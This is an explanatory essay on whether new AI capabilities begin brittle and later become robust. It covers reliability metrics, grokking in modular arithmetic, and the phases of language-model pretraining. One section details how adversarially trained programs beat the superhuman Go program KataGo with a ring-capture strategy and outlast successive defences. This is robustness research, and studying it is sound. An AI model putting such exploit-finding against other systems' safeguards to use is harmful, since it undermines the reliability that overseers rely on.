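# Do new AI capabilities start out brittle and become robust later?

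## What the claim says and how it can be tested

According to a common account of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), a system first acquires a new ability as a loose set of tricks that work on some questions and fail on others that look just as easy. The ability then becomes reliable with more training or in a newer system. If this account is right, an unreliable early version of an ability is a sign that a reliable one will follow.

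Here, a capability is what a model can do on a stated kind of task under stated conditions, which may differ from what it usually does. A capability is brittle if the model succeeds on some inputs or attempts but fails when the wording, the conditions or the random draw changes in a way that should not matter. It is robust if the model still succeeds despite such changes.

The systems in question are neural networks, large mathematical functions that turn an input, such as a text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them, determine what the function computes. Training means repeatedly feeding the network examples, measuring how wrong its outputs are and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows, so it takes research to find out whether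 they are tricks or something better. Developers often save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, which researchers can test as they would a finished model. Training also needs a random starting point, the seed, which sets the initial weights and often the order of the examples. Two training runs can differ only in their seed.

### Four statements in one

The account bundles together four statements:

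- (a) Early performance rests on heuristics or on memorization. A heuristic is a rule that gives the right answer on part of the possible inputs and has no guarantee on the rest. Memorization is fitting the particular training examples without a rule that carries over to new ones.
- (b) Early performance is unreliable.
- (c) A different and more general mechanism later replaces the early one.
- (d) Reliability follows from that replacement.

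The statements about heuristics and replacement concern the mechanism, meaning the computation inside the network, while the statements about reliability concern behaviour. Neither can be safely inferred from the other. For example, frequent failures don't show that a model is relying on heuristics.

A network that relies on a heuristic can look dependable if it is only tested on familiar inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers, the network design behind today's language models, to judge strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. One checks only that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones, and the other checks that they are also properly nested. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in the training data. When tested on strings such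 as ")(", which have equal counts but bad nesting, some networks judged by the counts, some by the nesting, and a few by the first symbol alone.

The networks that relied on the first symbol for unfamiliar strings did not do so for familiar ones, where it would have lowered their accuracy. Li and colleagues suspect that the trick comes from a circuit (a subset of a network's parts that carries out a particular computation) that formed early in training and that later training suppressed only on familiar inputs. Some of the networks that ended up counting also went through a phase in which their answers to unfamiliar strings matched the first-symbol trick. This small case supports the statement that heuristics come first, but it also suggests that an old heuristic can remain in a network that has learned a better rule.

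In the opposite case, the procedure is sound but the model carries it out badly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to common words. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had the correct total less than half the time.

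Small error rates can do that. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and never corrects itself, it gets through $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. The number of steps at which its success rate has fallen to $s$ is then about

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, that rises to about 693 steps. (Time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete by how long it takes humans, use the same idea.) The real models did worse than a constant error rate implies, because mistakes already in the transcript made further mistakes more likely. Models that write out their reasoning before answering largely avoided this effect, and one of them, GPT-5, executed more than 2,100 steps. The weaker models' near-perfect single steps followed by collapse suggest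 that they did not lack the method, but this evidence is behavioural and does not prove that they had a fully general adding circuit.

Replacement is the least secure of the four statements. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) tracks a heuristic and the correct algorithm in the weights of a network that learns whether points in a graph connect. The heuristic's share first grows and then shrinks, while the algorithm's share keeps growing. But this depends on the training data, and the network struggles to learn the algorithm when the training graphs exceed its capacity. The random seed and the size of the network also matter. In *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), the smallest networks almost never got past a shortcut on heavily imbalanced data (2 of 30 seeds in one setting, 0 of 30 in another). Two-layer networks did get past it, but some then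 slid back. When they began to perform correctly on inputs outside the training data, nearly all of their attention heads (the components that relate one part of the input to another) passed the test for a robust circuit, but only about two thirds did by the end of training.

Longer training can even replace a flexible method with a less flexible one. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes networks that first learned to work out answers from examples in the prompt, then switched to using answers stored in their weights as training continued.

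### Training steps and model generations

People who make the claim tend to switch between two meanings of "later": more training of the same model, and the release of a newer one. Researchers can study the first by following a single set of weights from checkpoint to checkpoint, with time measured in training steps. Across model generations, time means release dates. Developers train each generation separately, usually with different data and methods, and outsiders mostly see the finished model. When a 2026 model gets right what a 2024 model got wrong, the 2024 model hasn't changed, so no heuristic inside it has turned into an algorithm.

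There is a decent argument that the two time scales are linked anyway. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) compares checkpoints from one family of language models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion weights. A model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, was a better guide to its behaviour than its size or the computation used to train it. Early in training, models of every size learned to give higher probability to grammatical text with false content, but only the large ones later learned to lower that probability. This suggests that a fully trained small model resembles a partly trained large one, and that successive generations of models would go through the same stages as a single training run.

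That result comes from models that differ mainly in size, though, and successive commercial releases differ in much else. Even when only size varies, results from one training run per size can mislead. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers with hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs split into two clusters, one that handled the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but someone who trained a single model at each size could see a sudden jump or a smooth improvement, depending on the seed. The same split appeared when they reset the final layers of a real language model 80 times and retrained it on multiple-choice questions. Comparisons between released models nearly always rest on one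 run per generation.

A newer model can also be worse at something than an older one. *Advanced AI gets more unpredictable* (Axios, 2025) reports OpenAI's finding that its o3 model made up answers more than twice as often as its predecessor, o1, on one accuracy test, although o3 also got more answers right.

Evidence from checkpoints also doesn't establish what users will see. A model may leave its heuristic phase long before release, so that the public never uses the brittle version, or training may end too early for any generation to leave that phase.

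### Brittle when what changes?

The smallest change is to ask the same model the same question again. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the answers differ. Turning the randomness down does not fully remove these differences. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each task five times with the randomness setting at zero wherever the provider offered one, and outcomes still varied. Rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the server can be enough to change the result.

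Rewording changes the input but not the task. A customer-service model that can handle "cancel my subscription" should also handle "end my plan". Rabanser and colleagues score this separately from consistency on repeated instructions, as accuracy on paraphrased instructions divided by accuracy on the originals. The two scores can differ because a program with no randomness always gives the same answer to a repeated question but may still change it when someone rephrases the question.

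Other inputs fall outside the training range, meaning that the training data contained few or none like them. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) is the classic demonstration. It trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. On familiar material, the copies all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second, they scored anywhere from 0% to 66%. Many copies had evidently learned to assume that a sentence follows from another if it uses the same words, and ordinary test scores could not be used to tell which ones.

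Repetition, rewording and unfamiliar inputs all test how a system copes with variation that occurs naturally. An opponent who searches for failures poses a different test, because they need only one weakness they can exploit every time, however rare it is in normal use. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately exclude such attacks from their measure of reliability. They also point out that a less capable system can be "highly reliable within its envelope", so a system can be weak without being brittle.

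### Counting repeated attempts

Brittleness across repeated attempts is the easiest kind to put into numbers. Suppose a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Then

$$\text{pass@1} = p, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

Pass@1 is the average success rate on a single attempt, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For a set of tasks, one computes each figure for each task and then averages the results. This order matters when comparing, for example, an imaginary model A that succeeds half the time on every task with an imaginary model B that always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the rest.

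| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94% | 0.5⁴ ≈ 6% |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Models A and B get the same ordinary accuracy score, even though Model A can solve every task unreliably and Model B solves half of the tasks consistently and fails the rest. Model B is therefore not brittle across attempts. It could be using a heuristic that only works on half of the tasks, while Model A uses a general method but executes it poorly, but the results alone don't establish this.

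Real models combine the patterns of Model A and Model B. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, and tested them on simulated customer service. GPT-4o, then a leading model, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on one attempt and about 25% on all of eight attempts. If it had had a 61% chance of solving every task on each attempt, it would have solved only about 2% on all eight ($0.61^8$). So much of GPT-4o's success came from tasks it nearly always solved, as in Model B, while on many of the others its results varied by chance between attempts, as in Model A.

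By contrast, pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k samples is correct, can make a model look more reliable than it is. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested Codex, an early programming model, on 164 short problems. Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. On one example problem, each sample had a 0.5% chance of being correct, which gives a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 samples. That helps if an automatic test can pick out the working program, but not if someone must rely on a single answer.

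In practice nobody knows $p$. Researchers run each task $n$ times, count $c$ successes and ask how often $k$ runs drawn from those $n$ would include a success, or consist of nothing else:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Putting $c/n$ into the simpler formulas instead gives results that are biased low for pass@k and high for pass^k. The estimates also assume that earlier attempts do not affect later ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states this condition explicitly for agents, since an agent can leave behind a changed file or database. The estimates also need enough runs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses 20 for each of its 507 tasks, but *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes many papers for reporting only pass@1, often from a single run.

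### Superhuman Go programs that lose to bad players

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) found a weakness in KataGo that no number of games against ordinary opponents would have exposed. Go is a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, learned the game by playing against itself. It chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. At 4,096 visits, it is already much stronger than the best humans.

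Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network but not see its weights, and training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

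The attacker is weak at Go and loses to amateurs. Its only strategy is to get KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then capture the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

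KataGo's developers responded by starting a small fraction of its practice games from such ring positions. This attacker's score fell to 0 wins in 50 games against one of the new networks, but after further training the attacker won 47% of its games against the same network with more search. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences: more practice on ring positions, nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a vision transformer, which is a different network architecture.

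| KataGo version or other defender | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022 network, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| 2023 network, practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 network, more practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 network, a new non-ring attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 network, still more practice | 65,536 | 56% |
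| After nine rounds, last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows differ in attacker and in search, so they do not form a clean trend. More search usually helps the defender. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the attack that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won 27% when the network used 65,536 visits. The defences also made attacks harder. The newly trained attacker in the table won only 4% at 4,096 visits. But none of the defences withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, which human players easily learn to handle.

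KataGo's developer proposed that rings cause trouble because the original architecture had learned a local rule for deciding whether a group of stones is safe, one that fails on larger groups. Such a rule would be a heuristic in the sense above, reliable in nearly all normal play. The vision transformer was meant to test whether the architecture caused the weakness, and it lost to the same kind of attack. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that learning from self-play is the cause, though they have not shown it.

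The Go results are also relevant to how robustness changes with training. Wang and colleagues tested their attacks on three of KataGo's published checkpoints, playing without search. An attack that beat the strongest network also beat one from about a quarter of the way through training, but did not work well against a much earlier one. An attack tuned to that early checkpoint did not work well against the later two. Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But in this case, different stages of training had different weaknesses, so the strongest network's weakness was not just an early flaw that more training had yet to remove.

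## Modular arithmetic: a small network that memorizes first and generalizes later

KataGo's developer could only guess at the rule the program uses to judge a group of stones. Small networks that learn arithmetic tables are simple enough that researchers can work out the rule from the weights and track how it develops across checkpoints. These networks provide the clearest evidence so far that training can replace one mechanism with another.

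In modular arithmetic, numbers start again from zero when they reach a fixed value, the modulus, much as hours start again on a clock. Four hours after ten o'clock it is two o'clock, so 10 + 4 = 2 modulo 12. Modulo 113, 100 + 50 = 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. The full table of sums modulo 113 has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. A network can memorize the entries it sees during training or learn the rule behind all of them, but only the rule helps it with entries it hasn't seen.

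### The original experiment

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small Transformers (about 400,000 weights each) on part of such a table and tested them on the rest. They tried a dozen operations and wrote every number as an arbitrary symbol instead of in digits, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half of the table as training data. The network was nearly perfect on that half in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it did little better than guessing until about 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to get nearly everything right. Power and colleagues called this grokking, and the word now means generalization that comes long after a model has fitted its training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) measures the delay as the ratio of the time to generalize to the time to fit the training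 data, which is about 1,000 in this run.

This run is extreme. Power and colleagues trained the network without weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, to emphasize how late generalization can come. In another comparison, weight decay more than halved the amount of data a network needed to generalize, relative to most other settings they tried.

The delay was also long only when the training share was close to the minimum the network needed to generalize. On one task, combining permutations of five objects, this minimum was around 25–30% of the table. Near that minimum, removing one more percentage point of data raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%. With larger shares, accuracy on the training and held-out examples rose closer together. Some networks only memorized. For the formula $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, even training on 95% of the table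 did not produce generalization within the 100,000 steps allowed.

### The rule inside the network

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a one-layer Transformer performs addition modulo 113 after grokking it. The training set contained about 3,800 sums, 30% of the full addition table, and every training step used the whole set.

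The network turns addition into rotation. If a dial has 113 marks, turning its hand from 0 by $a$ marks and then by $b$ more leaves it at $a+b$ modulo 113, since a full turn brings it back to the start. The network uses five dials at once. On dial $k$, each unit moves the hand by $k$ marks instead of one, which is an angle of $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Nanda and colleagues call the values of $k$ the network's key frequencies, and in this network they were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

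1. The first layer converts each input number into the position of the hand on each dial, $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, and likewise for $b$.
2. The middle layers multiply and combine these values to get the position after both turns, using the school identities for the sum of two angles. With $x = w_k a$ and $y = w_k b$, these are

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\,\cos y - \sin x\,\sin y,$$
$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x\,\cos y + \cos x\,\sin y.$$

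3. For each possible answer $c$, the last layer in effect turns the hand back by $c$ marks' worth and checks how close it is to the starting point. It then adds up the results from all the dials:

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight that the network gives to dial $k$. The answer with the highest score wins.

One dial would not separate the right answer from the wrong ones well enough. In the 100 + 50 example, if all five dials count equally, the right answer, 37, scores the maximum of 1 on each dial, for a total of 5. The wrong answer 45 scores almost as high on the dial with $k=14$, at 0.998, but it scores −0.990 on the dial with $k=35$, and its total is only about 1.4.

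Wave patterns in the weights could be a by-product of something else, so Nanda and colleagues also tested the explanation by removing parts of the network's output. Removing the five key frequencies made the network do worse than guessing, while removing everything else cut its error by 70%. The formula above accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Four more networks with different seeds used the same method with other sets of three or four frequencies.

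*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the seed determines the frequencies, at least in a simpler two-layer network. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all frequencies. The frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights grows exponentially faster than the others, until the neuron carries only that frequency. Each neuron's signal is noisy, but the neurons settle into evenly spread positions, so their errors cancel, much as in a majority vote.

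### What changes while test accuracy looks flat

Once they knew the final rule, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They defined two progress measures, quantities computed from a network's internals that change gradually while a mechanism forms. Both use the loss, the measure of error that training is designed to reduce. Restricted loss is the error after keeping only the key frequencies in the output, so it measures how well the general circuit would do alone. Excluded loss is the error on the training data after deleting only the key frequencies, so it measures how well the network does by memorization alone.

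| Phase | Steps | Loss on training sums | Loss on unseen sums | Restricted loss (general circuit alone) | Excluded loss (memory alone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat and low | flat and high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During circuit formation, the ordinary test results stay flat for 8,000 steps while the network gradually shifts from memory to the general rule on the training sums. By the end of this phase the general circuit is in place, but the memorized material still interferes on unseen sums. Deleting the frequencies that the general circuit doesn't use improves accuracy before the network has removed them itself. The sudden jump in test accuracy therefore comes from removing the memorized material, some time after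 the general circuit has formed.

All five networks had finished memorizing by about step 1,400, but the later phases came at different times depending on the seed.

These measures are of limited use as an early warning, because Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to identify its key frequencies. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this as the usual procedure, in which researchers analyse the completed mechanism and then apply the measure to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues mention a variant that checks all 56 possible frequencies, so researchers don't need to know which ones the network will use, but they still need to know that the rule will consist of frequencies. Nanda and colleagues also had no way to predict when the jump would happen.

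### Circuit efficiency

It seems odd that a network with perfect training accuracy should change at all. But training reduces loss, and loss keeps falling as the network gives higher scores to answers that are already right. Higher scores generally take larger weights, and weight decay pushes weights down. In the usual formulation, training minimizes

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

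where $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) and $\alpha$, unrelated to the $\alpha_k$ above, sets the strength of the decay. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, build their explanation on this balance. They call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores with a small norm. If the general circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one, then shifting weight from memory to the rule lowers the total even though every training answer is already correct.

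That explains why the network ends up with the rule, but a delay also requires the general circuit to be slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two ready-made lookup tables, one correct on the whole task and one correct only on the training data. The simulation reproduced grokking when the general table was efficient but slow to learn. When they made the general table less efficient, test loss never fell, and when both tables were equally fast to learn, there was no delay.

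A memorizing circuit has to store each additional sum, so the norm it needs for a given score should grow with the training set. The general rule already covers new sums, so the norm it needs does not grow. Memorizing should therefore need a smaller norm than the general rule only when the dataset is below a critical size.

To test this, Varma and colleagues needed networks with only one of the two circuits. They got pure memorizers by training on random answers, where there is no rule to find, and nearly pure rule-followers by training on large parts of the table. As predicted, memorizers needed a larger norm when they had more to store, while rule-followers needed the same norm regardless of the amount of data. But results varied a lot between seeds, and the most efficient memorizers were more efficient than some of the rule-followers.

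Earlier results fit the same pattern. In experiments by Nanda and colleagues, networks that trained on 30–50% of the table grokked, those with 60% or more generalized immediately, and those with 10% or 20% had still not generalized after 40,000 steps. The modulus also mattered, since it changes the number of sums to store. When trained on 30% of the table, networks learned the rule immediately for modulus 401 (about 48,000 sums), but for modulus 53 (about 840 sums) they did not learn it unless weight decay was five times stronger. That last result is a little hard to square with the theory of Varma and colleagues, in which the strength of weight decay affects the speed of the switch but not the critical size. The failed runs may have been too short.

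### Networks that go back to memorizing

The strongest support for circuit efficiency comes from a prediction that learning curves alone would not suggest. If a network has learned the rule and training continues on fewer sums than the critical size, memorizing becomes more efficient than using the rule, and the network should return to memorizing.

Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole table until they got every sum right, then continued training on only a small subset of it. Although the subset didn't contradict the rule, accuracy on the other sums fell to nearly zero when the subset was small enough, while accuracy on the subset stayed at 100%. They named this ungrokking. The threshold in subset size was sharp and hardly moved when they changed the strength of weight decay, as their theory requires. They also saw ungrokking on many other table-filling tasks.

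Close to the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, which could leave a network with a mixture of both. Varma and colleagues tested this by training 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums. At least six settled at intermediate accuracy (semi-grokking), including one at 83%. Others paused before improving further. One network trained on 1,532 sums stayed at about 55% for ten million steps and then rose to 100%, perhaps because it had found a more efficient version of the rule. The critical size also varies with the network's starting point. A network that had already generalized fully could still get 70% of unseen sums right after further training on 800–1,000 sums, while one that started from scratch needed about 2,000. Varma and colleagues call the concept of a critical size oversimplified.

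Their account does not explain another kind of relapse. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) describes networks that grokked without weight decay and then lost much of their test accuracy after around ten million steps on the same data. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports such late drops in two kinds of network, one of which had learned modular addition. Neither a smaller dataset nor weight decay can be the cause here. Both kinds of relapse are a problem for the claim that abilities start brittle and become robust, because they show that a network can lose a general solution after reaching it.

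### Is weight decay the cause?

Varma and colleagues regard their reliance on weight decay as the biggest limitation of their theory, since networks can grok without it, as in the division run by Power and colleagues. Varma and colleagues suspect that ordinary training has some built-in tendency with a similar effect. But when Nanda and colleagues switched off weight decay in their own network, it memorized the training data and never generalized. Excluded loss never rose either, so the general circuit apparently never began to form. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, could replace weight decay.

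One rival account puts the blame on the starting point. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, argue that solutions which generalize lie at a moderate weight norm $w_c$, while solutions that merely fit the training data exist at any larger norm. A network that starts with norm $w_0 > w_c$ quickly finds one of the latter. Training loss is then almost flat, so only weight decay, of strength $\gamma$, still moves the weights:

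$$w(t) \approx w_0 e^{-\gamma t}, \qquad t_{\text{generalize}} \approx \frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\gamma}.$$

Halving the weight decay should double the delay before generalization, and it did in Liu and colleagues' toy network. They also induced grokking in handwritten digit recognition, which normally shows no such delay, by cutting the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarging the starting weights. For addition, they nearly eliminated the delay by holding the norm of the weights at a small value throughout training.

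*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to explanations of grokking based on a shrinking weight norm. A two-layer network trained without weight decay on 90% of the addition table modulo 23 grokked while its weight norm increased.

They attribute the delay to "lazy" training, in which a network fits the data with whatever internal features it happened to start with. As long as it is lazy, it behaves like a linear model,

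$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0),$$

where $w_0$ now means the full set of starting weights. Such a model can often fit the training examples, but it generalizes badly if the starting features do not suit the task. Only later does the network change the features themselves, which is called rich training or feature learning. Large starting weights make a network lazier, and so does multiplying its output by a large constant, because tiny changes in the weights are then enough to fit the data. By adjusting only that constant, Kumar and colleagues could lengthen the delay in the Transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied, or make it vanish.

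Rounding errors may explain some of the conflicting results on weight decay. As a network's scores grow, converting them into probabilities starts to require more precision than ordinary computer arithmetic has. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) found that this can stop a network from generalizing. With more precise arithmetic, or a conversion formula that tolerates large scores, networks grokked on the common test tasks without any regularization (weight decay, dropout or other methods that discourage overly complex solutions). So when a network without weight decay fails to generalize, rounding errors might be the cause.

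These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because circuit efficiency mainly explains which solution the network ends up with, while the lazy-to-rich account explains why the generalizing solution takes so long to appear. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that the weight norm and grokking are often correlated, but that the causal relationship remains unclear. The safest reading is that weight decay is a strong cause of grokking in the standard experiments but isn't necessary in general.

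### Theory and experiments from 2025 and 2026

Liu and colleagues gave an informal picture of fast fitting and slow shrinking. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, turned it into a theorem. They study weights that follow

$$\dot w = -\nabla F(w) - \lambda w,$$

where $F$ is the training loss and $\lambda$ a very small weight decay. At first the decay hardly matters, and the weights move to a point where the training loss can't be improved locally. Usually there is a whole connected surface of such points. After a time of order $1/\lambda$, the weights drift along this surface toward smaller norm. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) makes a similar argument, in which the weights take the direction that reduces the norm fastest without giving up the perfect fit.

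Boursier and colleagues state that their theorem concerns only optimization and does not imply any improvement on new data. That improvement requires the solutions with smaller norm to be the ones that generalize, which is often but not always true.

*To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that the whole sequence, including the late improvement on new data, can occur in ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of fixed features using weight decay.

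A model of this kind has one set of coefficients that slowly improves and no circuits to swap, so a grokking curve alone does not establish that one mechanism has replaced another. For modular addition, that conclusion depends on Nanda and colleagues' analysis of the weights.

Other recent work asks what sets the length of the delay. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks on modular arithmetic in 384 configurations and fitted the time at which generalization began:

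$$T \approx \frac{C}{D^{2.04}\,\lambda^{0.64}\,\eta^{0.50}\,H^{0.27}},$$

where $C$ is a constant, $D$ the amount of data, $\lambda$ the weight decay, $\eta$ the learning rate (which scales the size of each training step) and $H$ the width of the network. Doubling the data makes generalization come about four times sooner, and doubling the width only about 1.2 times. Doubling weight decay shortens the wait by about 36%, less than the halving that the formula of Liu and colleagues implies. The fit accounts for roughly 73% of the variation, so it is a rough guide and not a law.

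*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) links the delay between memorizing and generalizing to the difference in norm between the two solutions. All 20 of its networks grokked modular multiplication. In sparse parity, a network must tell whether a few relevant positions contain an odd or even number of ones. The memorizing solution to this task did not have the larger norm, and the networks reached high accuracy on training and test data at the same time.

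Even on modular addition, a network does not have to memorize first. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) limited the network's freedom to scale its internal values and to route information differently for different inputs, which made its design better match the symmetry of the task. This greatly shortened the delay between memorizing and generalizing, and in some cases removed it. The choice among ordinary designs seems to matter less. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026), Manir and Rupa found that grokking depends more on regularization and optimization settings than on architecture.

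It is also still somewhat unclear why training finds the dials. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training doesn't have to discover waves just because they can represent modular addition. It tries to derive the preference for particular frequencies from the statistics of the training data.

### How well the case fits the claim

This case supports replacement more than the other three statements in the claim. Researchers understand the later mechanism in detail, can measure its growth, and can delete it to show that the network depends on it. They know much less about the earlier mechanism. Varma and colleagues say they do not understand the memorizing algorithm, and they estimate its contribution as whatever the general circuit does not account for.

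The claim that early performance is unreliable fits these experiments poorly. After 1,400 steps, the network of Nanda and colleagues is reliable on the sums it has seen and bad at nearly all others. One could call that brittle on unfamiliar inputs, but someone who tested it only on new sums would conclude that it can't add, not that it adds unreliably. The semi-grokked networks do have a real partial ability, but Varma and colleagues had to search a narrow range of dataset sizes to find a handful of them. They also mention that some memorizing circuits give the same answer for $a+b$ and $b+a$, a very modest heuristic that would let a network answer some unseen sums without having learned the rule.

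The robustness at the end is also narrow. The tests cover the missing entries of a finite table, and the network has no symbol for any number above 112. The problems can't be reworded or made larger, so the experiments can't show whether the rule would still work under the changes that cause language models to make mistakes.

The delay occurs only when the network trains repeatedly on a small set of examples. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) used only 20% of the addition table modulo 97 because its networks generalized without the delay when trained on larger shares. Nanda and colleagues tested the role of repetition with ordinary addition of five-digit numbers. When a network trained on the same 700 sums again and again, it grokked. When it got new random sums at every step, which is closer to how language models encounter most of their text, performance on training and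 test sums improved together, in several jumps as the network learned one digit of the answer after another. Abilities can therefore appear suddenly without a memorizing phase first.

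## Language-model pretraining: gradual statistics, delayed generalization and abrupt skills

Language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, in which a network learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. It sees most of that text only about once, unlike the small networks that grokked modular addition. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) doubt that explanations of grokking apply to language models if they rely on a phase of perfect memorization. When nearly every example is new, training data and test data do not really differ.

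Evidence from pretraining supports one part of the claim, that heuristics come first. The evidence that language models memorize before they generalize is weaker. Some models learn a rule early in training and later replace it with a cruder one, the reverse of the claimed order.

### Word frequencies first, longer phrases later

An n-gram is a run of $n$ words. An n-gram model predicts the next word by counting which words have followed the same $n-1$ words in some body of text:

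$$P(w_n \mid w_1 \dots w_{n-1}) = \frac{\text{count}(w_1 \dots w_n)}{\text{count}(w_1 \dots w_{n-1})}.$$

With $n=1$, the prediction is each word's overall frequency. With $n=2$, the prediction depends on the previous word, so after "United" the model would predict "States" or "Kingdom". With $n=5$, it depends on the previous four words. These rules are heuristics because they ignore everything further back.

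Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, measured how closely language models follow such counts as training proceeds. They used 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. Many came from Pythia, a family of research models with 154 published checkpoints per training run, and others came from models that are not Transformers. They recorded the probability that each checkpoint gave to each of more than 110,000 words in web sentences that were not in the training data. They then approximated the logarithms of these probabilities with a weighted sum of three quantities: the logarithm of the word's frequency, the logarithm of its 5-gram probability, and how close its meaning is to that of the preceding words.

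In all the models, predictions first moved toward word frequency, then toward two-word sequences, then toward longer ones, moving away from the shorter sequences as they did so. The three quantities explained the largest share of the variation in the models' log-probabilities early in training, when the influence of word frequency peaked. That share was 86–98%, depending on the model. It then fell sharply but never dropped below 50% again, even for the largest models.

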